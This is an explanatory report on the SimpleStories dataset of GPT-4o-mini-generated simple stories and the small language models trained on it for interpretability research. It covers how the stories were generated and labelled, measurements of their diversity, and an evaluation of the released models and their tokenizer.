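# SimpleStories: a synthetic story dataset and small language models for interpretability research

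## Why SimpleStories was made and how its stories were generated

SimpleStories is an open dataset of short stories in simple language, with about two million stories each in English and Japanese. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model, wrote all of them to specification. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Dooms and colleagues, 2025) introduced the dataset in April 2025 as training text for very small language models, which researchers build to study how such models work internally. A family of these models followed. SimpleStories is meant to replace an older dataset, TinyStories, and much of its design was a response to complaints about TinyStories.

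### Why researchers train tiny models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. It does this using its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts little by little until the predictions fit the training text. Nobody can tell from these numbers alone why the model prefers one word to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out. Apollo Research's *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by about 30 researchers, describes the field's aim as understanding the computational mechanisms behind what a network can do.

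Interpretability researchers look for features, patterns in a model's internal activity that each correspond to one property of the text, such as "this is dialogue" or "this scene takes place at sea". A single neuron often takes part in many features. To separate them, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which represents the model's activity as a few active features from a large set. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a model that together produce one behaviour, such as completing a phrase that appeared earlier in the text.

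It is hard to test such tools on a model with billions of parameters, because so much of the model stays unexplained whatever the tool finds. In a tiny model, researchers can hope to explain everything and can notice what an explanation leaves out. *A List of 45+ Mech Interp Project Ideas* (Sharkey, 2024) presents proposals from the interpretability team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and several of them depend on models of this size. One is to write Python code for every rule researchers can find in a small story model's weights, then compare the code's performance with the model's. Another is to trace a two-layer model's computation from its first layer to its last. Lee Sharkey himself suggests a narrower project, which is to explain how a small model uses the first token of a text to predict the second. He argues that if researchers cannot do that, they have little hope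 of explaining anything harder.

An explanation of a tiny model may still not apply to a large one. A more immediate problem is that a tiny model trained on ordinary text does very little worth explaining.

### TinyStories and its faults

Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft Research set out to remove that difficulty in *TinyStories* (2023). Models with around 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, could rarely write consistent English for more than a few words, even after long training. Eldan and Li suspected that the training text was part of the cause. A model trained on Wikipedia has to learn both grammar and a huge number of facts, and a small model may not have the capacity for both. So they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand.

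Eldan and Li worried mainly about repetition, because a language model given the same request many times returns much the same story, even when the sampling settings make unlikely words more likely. They therefore collected about 1,500 basic words and put a random verb, noun and adjective from the list into each request, along with randomly chosen story features such as a dialogue or a bad ending. One sample prompt asks for the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", a dialogue and a bad ending. In the resulting story, a girl named Lily decorates her room in an ancient house, and then a thunderstorm brings the roof down on the decorations.

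Models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned to write fluent stories from this material, and slightly larger ones showed traces of reasoning. In one test story, Lily likes cats and dogs and asks her mother for a dog, but her mother says no. A model with 33 million parameters continued the story by having Lily ask her dad for a cat, while a model with 2.5 million had her ask her mother for a dog again. Eldan and Li also reported that the small models appeared substantially easier to interpret than large ones, with individual neurons that respond to tokens playing a common role in the sentence. This made TinyStories a standard testbed in interpretability.

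Users found many problems with TinyStories. Finke and colleagues count the string "Once upon a time" in 59% of the stories. They also object that the dataset covers only children's stories, when researchers might want simple language in general. The original version exists only in English, and the code behind it was never fully open. Some stories appear more than once, and others contain stray characters such as "â€œ", which usually result from reading a quotation mark in the wrong character encoding. Searching for words like "death" turns up graphic passages unsuitable for small children. SimpleStories, the project's community document, mentions grammatical errors and attributes some of the disturbing content to the "bad ending" instruction, since the protagonists who come to harm are often children.

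As Finke and colleagues say, the main TinyStories dataset is unlabeled, meaning that its stories come with no record of what they are about. But Eldan and Li also released a variant, TinyStories-Instruct, which puts a random subset of instructions before each story: words or a sentence to include, a short summary, or features from a list of six. It still lacks a consistent set of categories, such as topic or style, for every story. According to the community document, formulaic plots can help interpretability, because a model of formulaic text is presumably simpler. Its objection is that such text only crudely approximates natural language, so what researchers learn from it may not apply to much else.

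### Who made SimpleStories

The idea came out of the Apollo Research list, which Sharkey posted on 18 July 2024. In one entry, Dan Braun, then at Apollo, asked for a new, high-quality TinyStories dataset and a set of models to go with it. Apollo Research said it wanted them to test basic interpretability methods and to have a language model that researchers could reverse engineer completely. Braun credited the idea to Noa Nabeshima, an independent researcher who had already cleaned up the TinyStories text and trained a four-layer model on it. Braun also mentioned that subsidies for computing costs might be available.

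Braun and Nabeshima co-authored the resulting paper, but SimpleStories was not solely an Apollo project. The lead author, Lennart Finke, was at ETH Zürich, and the first version also listed Thomas Dooms (University of Antwerp), Mat Allen (Dioptra) and Juan Diego Rodriguez (University of Texas at Austin) as authors. The first version names Apollo Research and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, as funders, while the third names Dan Braun and Anthropic.

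A short paper on SimpleStories appeared on 27 April 2025 at a workshop on synthetic data in Singapore, hosted by ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Finke (2025), in *SimpleStories*, announced the dataset and models on the AI Alignment Forum on 3 May, quoting Braun's complaints about TinyStories and hoping that the new dataset would be better for every use in interpretability. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) later published a longer paper with the same title as the first in the Datasets and Benchmarks Track of the NeurIPS 2025 conference. This version adds Chandan Sreedhara and Thomas Marshall, for a total of eight authors, and also covers the models trained on the stories.

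### From prompt to story

The generating program keeps a fixed template with blanks, fills the blanks at random from lists of options, and sends the result to GPT-4o-mini. These inserted values are the prompt settings, and they are what "parameterized" in the paper's title refers to; the word has nothing to do with a model's parameters. Finke and colleagues print one filled-in prompt in full. It asks for twelve short stories of two paragraphs each, in very basic words, without numbers or headlines, and with "The End." between them. The stories should differ from one another as much as possible, and no two should start the same way. The remaining blanks hold these values:

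| Prompt setting | Options in the list | Stories that receive it | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theme | 63 | all | Responsibility |
| Topic | 48 | all | secret societies |
| Style | 23 | all | lyric |
| Narrative feature | 26 | all | inner monologue |
| Grammar feature | 31 | 50% | progressive aspect |
| Author persona | 23 | 33% | someone curious |

(The progressive aspect is the "was walking" form of the verb. A "narrative feature" or "grammar feature" is an instruction in a prompt and should not be confused with a feature inside a model.)

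Eldan and Li had varied single words. Finke and colleagues vary what a story is about and how it is told. The program can store these settings with the stories, so they also serve as labels. In the prompt, however, a story should "ideally" have the narrative feature and should show the grammar feature "where it makes sense". The labels therefore record what was requested, and GPT-4o-mini could leave some of it out.

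Each request specifies a length of one to nine paragraphs per story, with all nine lengths equally common. The number of stories requested is inversely proportional to their length. The example totals 24 paragraphs, so by the same rule a batch of one-paragraph stories would have 24 stories, and a batch of nine-paragraph stories would have two or three. Batching saves money because each batch needs the long instructions only once. It also produces sets of stories that develop one underlying idea in different ways. The drawback is that stories from the same batch share all their settings.

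Finke and colleagues expected users to want a tokenizer that treats whole words as single tokens, which only works with a limited vocabulary. Language models tend to invent names, which would enlarge the vocabulary, so the team prompted GPT-4o-mini to leave characters nameless or pick names from a supplied list, and to build any other proper name from common words.

### The opening word

The last blank in the template specifies the part of speech and first letter of the story's opening word. In the example, the word should be a noun that begins with p. Other prompts ask for an adjective, an adverb or a preposition. The program picks the letter at random, weighted by how often each letter occurs in a reference corpus. Four parts of speech and 26 letters allow 104 combinations.

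This rule helps make the stories more varied because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. The first token of a story depends only on the prompt. If the prompts are similar, the probabilities for the first token are similar too, and a model that gives "Once" a high probability will pick it again and again. After "Once", "upon" is nearly certain, and a few words later comes a little girl with a name. Two stories that have to open with different words differ from the first token, and every later token builds on that difference. Finke and colleagues credit the opening rule, together with the varied settings and the batches, with keeping stories distinct from the first token onwards, even across millions of them. The rule is a request like the others ("If you can"), so some stories may well break it.

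The usual way to get variety is to add randomness when the model picks its tokens, by raising a setting called temperature. This flattens the probabilities, so unlikely tokens come up more often. But Finke and colleagues found that certain phrases stayed too common even at high temperatures, and a model that often picks unlikely tokens is also more likely to stray from its instructions. Since their variety came from the prompts, they could exclude the unlikely tokens instead. They used nucleus sampling, which Ari Holtzman and colleagues described in 2019, with a threshold of p = 0.9.

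At each step, nucleus sampling takes the possible next tokens in order from most to least probable until their probabilities add up to at least p. It discards the rest, rescales the kept probabilities to add up to 1, and draws the next token from the kept set. Suppose p is 0.9 and four tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The first two add up to only 0.80, but the third brings the total to 0.95, so the fourth is discarded. After rescaling, the three kept tokens have probabilities of about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. In a real vocabulary, the discarded tail consists of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together can make up as much as a tenth of the total. Without the cut, a model could draw from that tail as often as once in ten tokens, so it would have many chances to go wrong in a story of 200 tokens.

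### How much ground the settings cover

Every story has a theme, a topic, a style and a narrative feature, and the lists for these four allow 63 × 48 × 23 × 26 = 1,808,352 combinations. The roughly two million English stories cover fewer combinations than that, because each request produced a batch of stories with the same four settings. If all requests came to about 24 paragraphs, as the example does, these stories took between 265,000 and 420,000 requests, depending on whether the nine lengths are equally common among requests or among stories. They would then cover fewer than a quarter of the possible combinations. Some options are also near-duplicates, such as "lost cities" and "lost civilizations", "outer space" and "space exploration", or "a nested structure" and "a story within a story". The 1.8 million is best read as a measure of how rarely two batches will share all four settings.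 If the program draws themes evenly, each of the 63 should have around 30,000 stories, which is a more useful figure for a researcher who wants many stories on one theme.

Finke and colleagues chose some of the themes with AI alignment in mind, meaning research on whether AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. They give Cooperation, Betrayal and Long-Term Thinking as examples, and the list also includes Deception, Scheming, Honesty, Trust, Power and Agency. Because the stories are labelled by theme, a researcher can look for where a small model represents deception, for example, and compare that with what the model does on stories about teamwork.

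### What the release contains

The dataset is on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. It holds about two million labeled stories per language, and a test set of about 20,000 stories for checking a model on text it has not seen in training. Each story comes with precomputed measurements, including its word count and its Flesch-Kincaid grade, an estimate of the school grade a reader needs. There is also an interactive map of the stories. The code for training the models is public, and so is the program that fills in the prompts, so anyone can change the lists and generate a different dataset.

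The stories are unfiltered. The community document contained a promise to drop the "bad ending" instruction and filter the text, and Finke and colleagues also expected to need a filter. They decided against one after manual keyword searches found no violent stories, which they attributed to better alignment of commercial models since TinyStories. Such searches can miss violent stories that don't contain the chosen keywords, and the option lists include the theme Revenge, a tragic style, and the personas "someone evil" and "a cruel person". Anyone who needs text that is certain to suit children would have to check further.

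Much less is known about the Japanese half. Finke and colleagues say that the categories of settings carry over to many languages, but that the options within them may not. They also say that a dataset should balance an international outlook with the tropes and traditions of its own language. They evaluated only the English stories because they had no fair comparison for the Japanese ones.

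## How varied the stories are and how well the labels fit

Finke and colleagues tested how varied the English stories are and how well the labels describe them. There is good evidence that SimpleStories is less repetitive than TinyStories, but weaker evidence that it is equally simple. Some labels fit the stories much better than others.

### Repeated phrases

The simplest measure of variety is a count of n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Finke and colleagues sampled a random tenth of each dataset and calculated the share of stories that contained each 4-gram. Starting from the most common, they dropped any 4-gram that shared more than two words with one they had already kept. Otherwise, overlapping fragments such as "upon a time there" would fill the top places.

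| Rank | TinyStories | Share of stories | SimpleStories | Share of stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | once upon a time | 59.38% | took a deep breath | 7.49% |
| 2 | there was a little | 28.24% | the sun began to | 4.95% |
| 3 | a little girl named | 16.52% | from that day on | 4.32% |
| 6 | a little boy named | 5.79% | as the sun set | 3.40% |
| 10 | went to the park | 4.30% | thought for a moment | 2.77% |
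| 20 | they like to play | 3.42% | the magic of the | 2.09% |

The most common phrase in TinyStories is eight times as common as the most common phrase in SimpleStories. From sixth place down, a TinyStories phrase is only about one and a half times as common as the SimpleStories phrase of the same rank. Finke and colleagues trace the outliers in TinyStories to near-identical first sentences, which their rule for the opening word was meant to prevent. Most of the improvement is therefore in how stories begin.

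SimpleStories has stock phrases of its own. Its 20 most common 4-grams include "felt a spark of", "felt a rush of", "felt the weight of" and "felt a sense of", which together could appear in as many as one story in eight. Phrases about taking a deep breath are also common, and "laughter filled the air" appears in 2.3% of the stories. The top 20 also includes phrases with the names Mia, Leo and Samuel. About 3% of stories contain "a girl named Mia", which would be around 60,000 in the full dataset, and the phrases with Leo and Samuel are nearly as common. This is partly due to the supplied list of names.

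### Repeated sentence patterns

Two stories can share no phrases and still use the same grammatical patterns. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to measure this in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*. A program replaces every word with its part of speech, then looks for recurring sequences, which they call syntactic templates. For example, "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share almost no words, but both follow the sequence article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. The program takes the 100 most frequent sequences in a collection of texts as its templates, and the template rate is the share of texts that contain at least one of them. Longer texts have more chances to contain a template, so Shaib and colleagues also divide the average number of templates per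 text by the average number of words.

For sequences of six, Finke and colleagues report a template rate of 88.9% for SimpleStories and 100% for TinyStories, with 0.016 and 0.026 templates per token. At each dataset's average story length, that is about 3.6 templates per story in SimpleStories and 4.6 in TinyStories. This improvement is much smaller than the one in the phrase counts. Shaib and colleagues found 0.014 templates per token in textbook passages, blog posts, stories and similar texts that OLMo-7B, an open language model, wrote from instructions. The comparison is rough because the text types and sample sizes differ, but SimpleStories doesn't look unusually free of templates.

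The paper's appendix also lists individual patterns, and several of its figures are hard to believe. It reports that 100% of TinyStories stories contain the pattern of "a little girl named Lily." (with the full stop). But in the phrase counts, "a little girl named" appears in 16.52% of stories and "a little boy named" in 5.79%, and the appendix gives 29.9% for the very similar pattern of "was a little boy named Mark". Other nouns and adjectives fit the pattern too, but it is implausible that they account for every remaining story. The 100% figure equals the overall template rate for TinyStories, so it may be in the wrong place.

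The many entries of 0.0 are also suspect. One of them would mean that no TinyStories story has a sentence built like "The beast thought for a moment". More likely, 0.0 means that the pattern was not among that dataset's 100 most common. Eight patterns have a nonzero figure for both datasets, and all eight are more common in SimpleStories. The pattern of ", she felt a strange tingling" occurs in 28.4% of SimpleStories stories and 11.2% of TinyStories stories. SimpleStories has longer stories, which explains some of this gap but probably not all of it.

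Finke and colleagues also use three general scores of repetition:

- The compression ratio is the size of the text divided by its size after a program such as gzip has compressed it. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio means low diversity.
- Self-BLEU treats each text in turn as a reference and measures how many short runs of words the other texts share with it. High values again mean low diversity.
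- N-gram diversity divides the number of different n-grams by the total number of n-grams, for n from 1 to 4, and adds up the four results. Here a high value means high diversity.

Text length distorts compression ratio and n-gram diversity. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) scored a set of news articles averaging 452 words, then scored only the first three sentences of each. The compression ratio was 2.62 for the full articles and 2.37 for the openings, while n-gram diversity was 2.64 for the full articles and 3.04 for the openings. Both measures therefore make longer texts look more repetitive. Self-BLEU depends little on length. SimpleStories stories are 28% longer than TinyStories ones (224.6 words on average against 175.4), so the two length-sensitive measures are biased against SimpleStories unless the texts are first cut to equal length.

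None of these scores measures whether the plots differ. That matters because GPT-4o-mini seems to write a narrow range of stories when prompts give little detail. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) reports homogeneity and cultural stereotyping in 11,850 stories that the same model wrote from minimal prompts, most of which named a nationality. The SimpleStories prompts specify far more, which should make the plots more varied, but word counts cannot show by how much.

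### Reading level

The formula for the Flesch-Kincaid school grade is

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

A text with 8 words per sentence and 1.3 syllables per word gets a grade of about 2.9. Finke and colleagues found an average of 3.08 for SimpleStories and 2.55 for TinyStories, with standard deviations of 1.24 and 1.49, so their grades overlap heavily. On average, SimpleStories is about half a school grade harder, equivalent to adding between one and two words per sentence.

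The formula uses only the length of words and sentences. Some SimpleStories prompts specify a reverse timeline or an unreliable narrator, which can make a story hard to follow even if every word has one syllable.

### A language model as judge

Finke and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to score the stories. They gave it 200 sets of four random stories (800 stories), each set from one dataset, and asked it to rate each set from 0 to 100 for simplicity, diversity of style and diversity of content. They asked it to write a short explanation before scoring, which tends to improve accuracy. SimpleStories scored much higher on both kinds of diversity, and the difference in simplicity was not statistically significant.

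GPT-4o-mini, the judge, also wrote SimpleStories, so it may rate its own kind of prose more highly. It also presumably applies the same standard for what counts as a different style as it did when writing the stories. A judge model from another developer, or a few human readers, would have made the result more convincing.

It is also unclear how much information the scores add to the phrase counts. If 59% of TinyStories stories contain "once upon a time", then about 81% of four-story sets will have the phrase in at least two stories. For "took a deep breath" in SimpleStories, the share of sets is 3%. A judge could give TinyStories low marks for variety because of the opening lines alone. Four stories are also too few to reveal a plot that appears once in every 50 stories.

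The lack of a significant difference in simplicity does not show that the two datasets are equally simple, and the reading grades suggest that they are not quite. Finke and colleagues call automated measures of diversity imperfect and advise people to compare random samples by eye.

### Whether the labels describe the stories

The labels record only what the prompts requested, so Finke and colleagues had the judge read 200 stories and guess, from the full list of options, which one each prompt had contained. They did this for the four labels that every story has. There are 48 topics, so random guessing would be right once in 48 tries, and chance for the other labels likewise depends on the number of options.

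| Label | Options | Chance | Judge correct | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 48 | 2.1% | 49% | 24 |
| Theme | 63 | 1.6% | 22.5% | 14 |
| Narrative feature | 26 | 3.8% | 15.5% | 4 |
| Style | 23 | 4.3% | 14.5% | 3 |

All four results are too far above chance to be plausibly explained by luck (p < 0.001). With 200 stories, the margin of error is about seven percentage points for topic and five for style and narrative feature, which is too large to rank the last two. The topic label is clearly informative, but the judge disagreed with the style label about six times in seven.

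The judge's answer can differ from the label for several reasons. GPT-4o-mini may not have followed the instruction, making the label wrong. The judge may have misclassified a story that does have the requested style. Or the options may overlap. If the label is "light-hearted" and the judge answers "playful", the test counts an error, though both words probably fit. Themes also overlap, since a story about Teamwork is usually also about Cooperation and often about Friendship.

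Finke and colleagues made no special effort to improve the judge's answers, so they regard the percentages as a lower bound on label quality. That seems reasonable if a good label only has to describe its story accurately. A stronger judge would probably agree with the labels more often, as would a judge that only had to check whether a given label fits. But many users will want labels that sort the stories into distinct groups. For them, the overlap between "playful" and "light-hearted" is a fault in the labels that a better judge can't fix.

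The test left out grammar features and author personas, because only some of the stories have them.

### Two studies that rely on the labels

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) used the labels to control how varied a training set was. The paper studies a side effect of fine-tuning, which trains a general language model further on example answers so that it follows instructions. This tends to narrow the range of things the model writes about. The proposed remedy is to first train the model on text with short tags for topic, place and so on. Fine-tuning then teaches it to write answers that fit given tags, without changing how it chooses tags. After fine-tuning, the model picks a tag from its original, wide range and writes an answer to fit it.

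To test this, Springer and colleagues drew training sets of about 200,000 stories each from SimpleStories, varying how diverse the stories were. Some sets had 5, 14 or 48 topics in equal proportions, and others had 8, 12 or 23 personas. Five of the 48 topics supply about 208,000 stories, so a much smaller dataset would not have been enough. They measured variety as entropy, which is log₂ k bits for k equally common options, so 5 topics give 2.32 bits and 48 give 5.58. They then fine-tuned models with 2.5 billion parameters on each set, using both the ordinary method and their own. Another language model, Qwen3, labelled the stories these models wrote by topic and persona.

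With ordinary fine-tuning, the variety of the output depended on the variety of the training set. The new method greatly reduced this dependence and almost eliminated it for personas.

The topic half of this experiment uses the best of the labels. Its smallest subset is a little narrower than it looks, because the five topics include both "treasure hunts" and "hidden treasures". If these count as one topic, the entropy is 1.92 bits. The persona half is riskier because nobody had checked whether the personas leave any trace in the text. If they left none, the persona subsets would all be much the same, and a flat result would mean little. But ordinary fine-tuning should then have given a flat result too, whereas Springer and colleagues report that it tracked the training data.

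In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) used the style labels to choose stories for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to read. They took 500 stories from each of five styles (adventurous, classic, light-hearted, melancholic and tragic) and held out another 500 stories for testing. After each sentence, they asked Llama to rate the happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust in the story so far, each from 0 to 10. In one story, a boy named Samuel falls down a hole, finds frightened creatures trapped in a cave and frees them. The happiness rating drops when he falls and recovers when he frees the creatures.

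Bigelow and colleagues then recorded Llama's internal activity while it read the same stories without any questions. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to that activity, predicted the emotion ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also mapped the six emotions twice, once from the ratings and once from the internal activity, and the distances between emotions on the two maps had a correlation of 0.92. When they altered the activity to make Llama rate a story as sadder, its anger ratings also rose, and ratings for emotions that were close on the map generally changed together.

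The dataset itself affected one result. As a control, Bigelow and colleagues repeated the analysis with six concepts they expected to be unrelated, and the two maps still had a correlation of 0.71. They point out that animals and magic tend to appear together in these stories because so many of the animals talk.

Weak style labels do not undermine the main findings, because the analysis uses Llama's ratings and the labels served only to pick the stories. They could still have made the sample less varied than planned. If many stories labeled "tragic" end happily, there are fewer very sad passages to work with. Bigelow and colleagues built their maps from the 1,000 sentences rated highest for each concept, which helps to find such passages only if the stories contain them. A study that compared the "tragic" stories with the "light-hearted" ones as groups would depend much more on the labels,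 and would first need to check that the two groups differ.

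## The released models and how well they write

Finke and colleagues trained five small language models on the English stories. GPT-4o-mini scored the stories these models wrote higher than stories from an older, larger TinyStories model. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the new dataset, because the architecture and tokenizer also changed.

### The five models

All five models are transformers built like Meta's Llama. A transformer looks up an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. The length of the list is the model's width. In each layer, parts called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a second step transforms the numbers at each position.

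| Model | Layers | Width | Heads | Embeddings with 4,096 tokens | Embeddings with GPT-2's 50,257 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25M | 4 | 128 | 4 | 0.52 million | 6.4 million |
| 5M | 6 | 256 | 4 | 1.0 million | 12.9 million |
| 11M | 6 | 384 | 6 | 1.6 million | 19.3 million |
| 30M | 10 | 512 | 8 | 2.1 million | 25.7 million |
| 35M | 12 | 512 | 8 | 2.1 million | 25.7 million |

Each model has a context length of 512 tokens, which is enough for most of the stories. The project document that Finke shared for feedback includes Joseph Bloom's request for models with different context lengths, since he thought much interesting behaviour probably depends on longer texts. The team marked the request as done, but all five released models have the same context length.

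Finke and colleagues trained the models with AdamW, a standard method for adjusting parameters, on batches of 128 pieces of text. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, rose to 0.0001 over the first 100 steps and then fell along a cosine curve. A single A100, a data-centre GPU, can train any of the models within 12 hours. A researcher with modest funds could therefore retrain the whole family, for instance to check whether a finding depends on the random starting values.

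### The tokenizer

An embedding table has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row's length equals the model's width. In the smallest model, the 4,096 rows contain about two fifths of the parameters. With GPT-2's tokenizer, which the TinyStories models use, the table would be almost nine times as large as the rest of the model. Most of its rows would represent words and word pieces that hardly ever occur in simple stories.

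Finke and colleagues built their vocabulary with WordPiece, a method that starts from a small alphabet and repeatedly joins two existing pieces into a longer one. They first searched the stories for common English prefixes and suffixes, such as "un", "re", "ed", "ing" and "ly", and added these to the starting alphabet. Common words get their own token, and the tokenizer splits the rest. The splits do not always follow English grammar. For a one-layer model in the same paper, the tokenizer splits "rippled" into "ripp" and "led", and "pumpkins" into "pumpk" and "ins".

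A drawback of a small vocabulary is that it splits more words into pieces, so stories take up more tokens and the model has to learn which pieces belong together.

### The second release

The team later released a second version of all five models, called V2. According to the SimpleStories model card, V2 has a vocabulary of 4,019 tokens and trained for more epochs, or passes through the data. The vocabulary is 77 tokens smaller than before, which hardly affects size because it removes fewer than 40,000 parameters even from the largest model. According to the card, the extra epochs improved evaluation scores, but it gives no figures. The team also saved checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different points in its training, so researchers can look for when a feature or circuit first appears.

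The user chandanms published the log of the V2 training runs in *Chandanms's workspace*. Each run used about 2 billion tokens (60,000 steps of 32,768 tokens), probably three or four passes through the stories. The five runs together took less than five hours.

The log also records each model's loss on test stories. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. For each token, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and then the negative of its natural logarithm. The loss is the average over all N tokens, and perplexity puts it in a form that is easier to picture:

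perplexity = exp(loss) = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens))

A lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time.

| V2 model | Test loss | Perplexity | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25M | 2.32 | 10.2 | 28 min |
| 5M | 1.88 | 6.6 | 50 min |
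| 11M | 1.74 | 5.7 | 46 min |
| 30M | 1.57 | 4.8 | 1 h 16 min |
| 35M | 1.55 | 4.7 | 1 h 29 min |

The final training loss is only 0.02 to 0.04 below the test loss, so little of the models' fluency probably comes from memorising stories.

### Scores from the judge model

A model with low perplexity can still write a rambling story, so Finke and colleagues generated 200 stories with each first-release model and another 200 with TinyStories-33M. They asked GPT-4o-mini to score each story from 0 to 100 for originality, coherence, grammar and overall quality, and told it to ignore spacing and capitalization when judging grammar. An early model card lists the largest SimpleStories model's scores as 90.8 for grammar, 85.7 for coherence, 81.5 for quality and 72.5 for originality.

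Finke and colleagues say that their models consistently beat TinyStories-33M on all four measures, but also that it nearly matches their best model on grammar. Both claims can be true only if all five of their models have almost the same grammar score, which seems unlikely given how much worse the smallest model is at predicting text. The larger models probably do have an advantage in coherence and quality, but the claim about grammar looks too broad.

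The judge may again favour its own kind of prose, which the SimpleStories models learned to imitate. *Preference Leakage* (2025) tested for this kind of bias by having three language models each generate training data for a student model, then judge the students against one another. Its score measures how far each judge favours its own student. The comparison with TinyStories-33M is similar, although the judge is related to both sides. Older OpenAI models wrote TinyStories, but the judge is much more closely related to the SimpleStories models.

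A low score can also reflect a model's training data, even if the model learned it well. A perfect imitation of TinyStories would often open with "Once upon a time" and might lose points for originality. Finke and colleagues could have scored some stories from each training set on the same four criteria to show how close each model comes to its training data. The judge also saw only one story at a time, so it could not detect whether a model kept writing the same one.

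### Separating the tokenizer from the stories

To find out where the improvement came from, Finke and colleagues compared four models. Each row of this table differs from the one above mainly in one respect:

| Training stories | Architecture | Tokenizer | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | original | GPT-2 | 68 million |
| TinyStories | Llama | GPT-2 | 65 million |
| SimpleStories | Llama | GPT-2 | 65 million |
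| SimpleStories | Llama | custom | 35 million |

Switching the TinyStories model to the Llama architecture raised its scores, particularly for originality and coherence, but they stayed below those of the final model. The next step, changing the dataset from TinyStories to SimpleStories with everything else about equal, is the best test of the dataset itself, though Finke and colleagues do not discuss it. Replacing GPT-2's tokenizer with the custom one then added 26.7 points for coherence and 27.5 for quality.

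The tokenizer has a surprisingly large effect. If the scores on the early model card are the ones used here, the version with the GPT-2 tokenizer scored only about 59 for coherence, despite having almost twice as many parameters. This may be because a large vocabulary takes longer to learn, since each rare token appears in only a few stories. The V2 models reportedly improved with more epochs, so the first models may not have finished learning, and longer training might narrow the gap. The error bars don't show whether it would, because they cover only the variation among 200 stories from one model. Bias towards GPT-4o-mini's own prose is less of a concern in this comparison, since both models were trained on SimpleStories.

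Finke and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train a custom tokenizer for TinyStories, which might have improved that model just as much. They also did not compare their tokenizer with one trained using byte-pair encoding, the method behind GPT-2's. They credit the result partly to "morphological awareness", meaning the built-in prefixes and suffixes, but their test does not establish this, because any vocabulary of about 4,000 tokens fitted to these stories might have done as well.

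They could also have compared the tokenizers without a judge, by dividing the total loss over a story by its number of characters. Perplexity per token isn't comparable between tokenizers, because a token from a larger vocabulary usually covers more text and is harder to predict.

The abstract also claims better "sample efficiency", which means learning more from the same amount of text. Testing this would require scores for models trained on equal amounts of text from each dataset. The published scores are for finished models of different sizes, so they are mostly evidence about how well the models use their parameters.

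### The smallest model that writes grammatically

Finke and colleagues say in the conference abstract that they moved the frontier for the smallest language model that outputs grammatical English. The preprint has "grammatical natural language" instead, but "English" fits the evidence better because they tested no other language.

Which of two models is smaller depends on whether embeddings count as parameters. The parameter counts in the SimpleStories model names include embeddings, but those in the TinyStories names don't, so TinyStories-33M has 68 million parameters in total. Finke and colleagues recommend counting all parameters. They cite Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song, who traced much of a disagreement between two well-known scaling laws to this same difference in counting.

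Counting all parameters also has problems. According to the project document, TinyStories uses only the 10,000 most common tokens of its tokenizer, so about 40,000 rows of the embedding table are unused. Without them, TinyStories-33M would have about 37 million parameters, close to the largest SimpleStories model. Counts can also differ for the same file. Hugging Face automatically counts 41.2 million parameters for the first 35M model, perhaps because the file also stores fixed tables that training does not adjust.

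The claim may well be correct if all embedding parameters are included in the count. A model with GPT-2's full vocabulary and a width of 25 would exceed 1.25 million parameters on embeddings alone. But Finke and colleagues set no standard for "grammatical", and they tested only one TinyStories model, TinyStories-33M, although Eldan and Li had trained far smaller ones. They also say in their limitations section that they did not look for the lower limit, so the 1.25M model is only the smallest one they trained.

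### Models trained by other researchers

Several groups have trained their own models on the stories. In *Spectral Reach*, Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2 models of several sizes to study scaling laws, which describe how loss regularly falls as models grow. They chose SimpleStories because such laws appear there at a scale that needs only modest compute. Training loss followed a power law, so each doubling in model size cut the loss by the same percentage. The V2 models roughly fit this pattern from 5M upwards, with loss falling about 7% per doubling.

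To explain why larger models learn more, Nikolaou and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how adjusting a model to improve one prediction changes its other predictions. The matrix can be broken down into separate patterns, and a model learns the strong ones first. The "spectral position" is the average strength of the patterns that the model is currently learning:

spectral position = Σ (pattern's share of the current error signal) × (pattern's share of total strength)

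Suppose two patterns have 90% and 10% of the total strength. If the strong one makes up 80% of the error signal, the spectral position is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Once the model has mostly learned that pattern and its share of the error signal has fallen to 10%, the spectral position is 0.18. In the experiments, spectral position fell during training and fell further in larger models, which suggests that larger models keep learning from weak patterns after smaller ones have stopped. Nikolaou and colleagues found the same with image data, so the result isn't limited to these stories. They add that establishing the mechanism would take experiments that change the spectral position directly.

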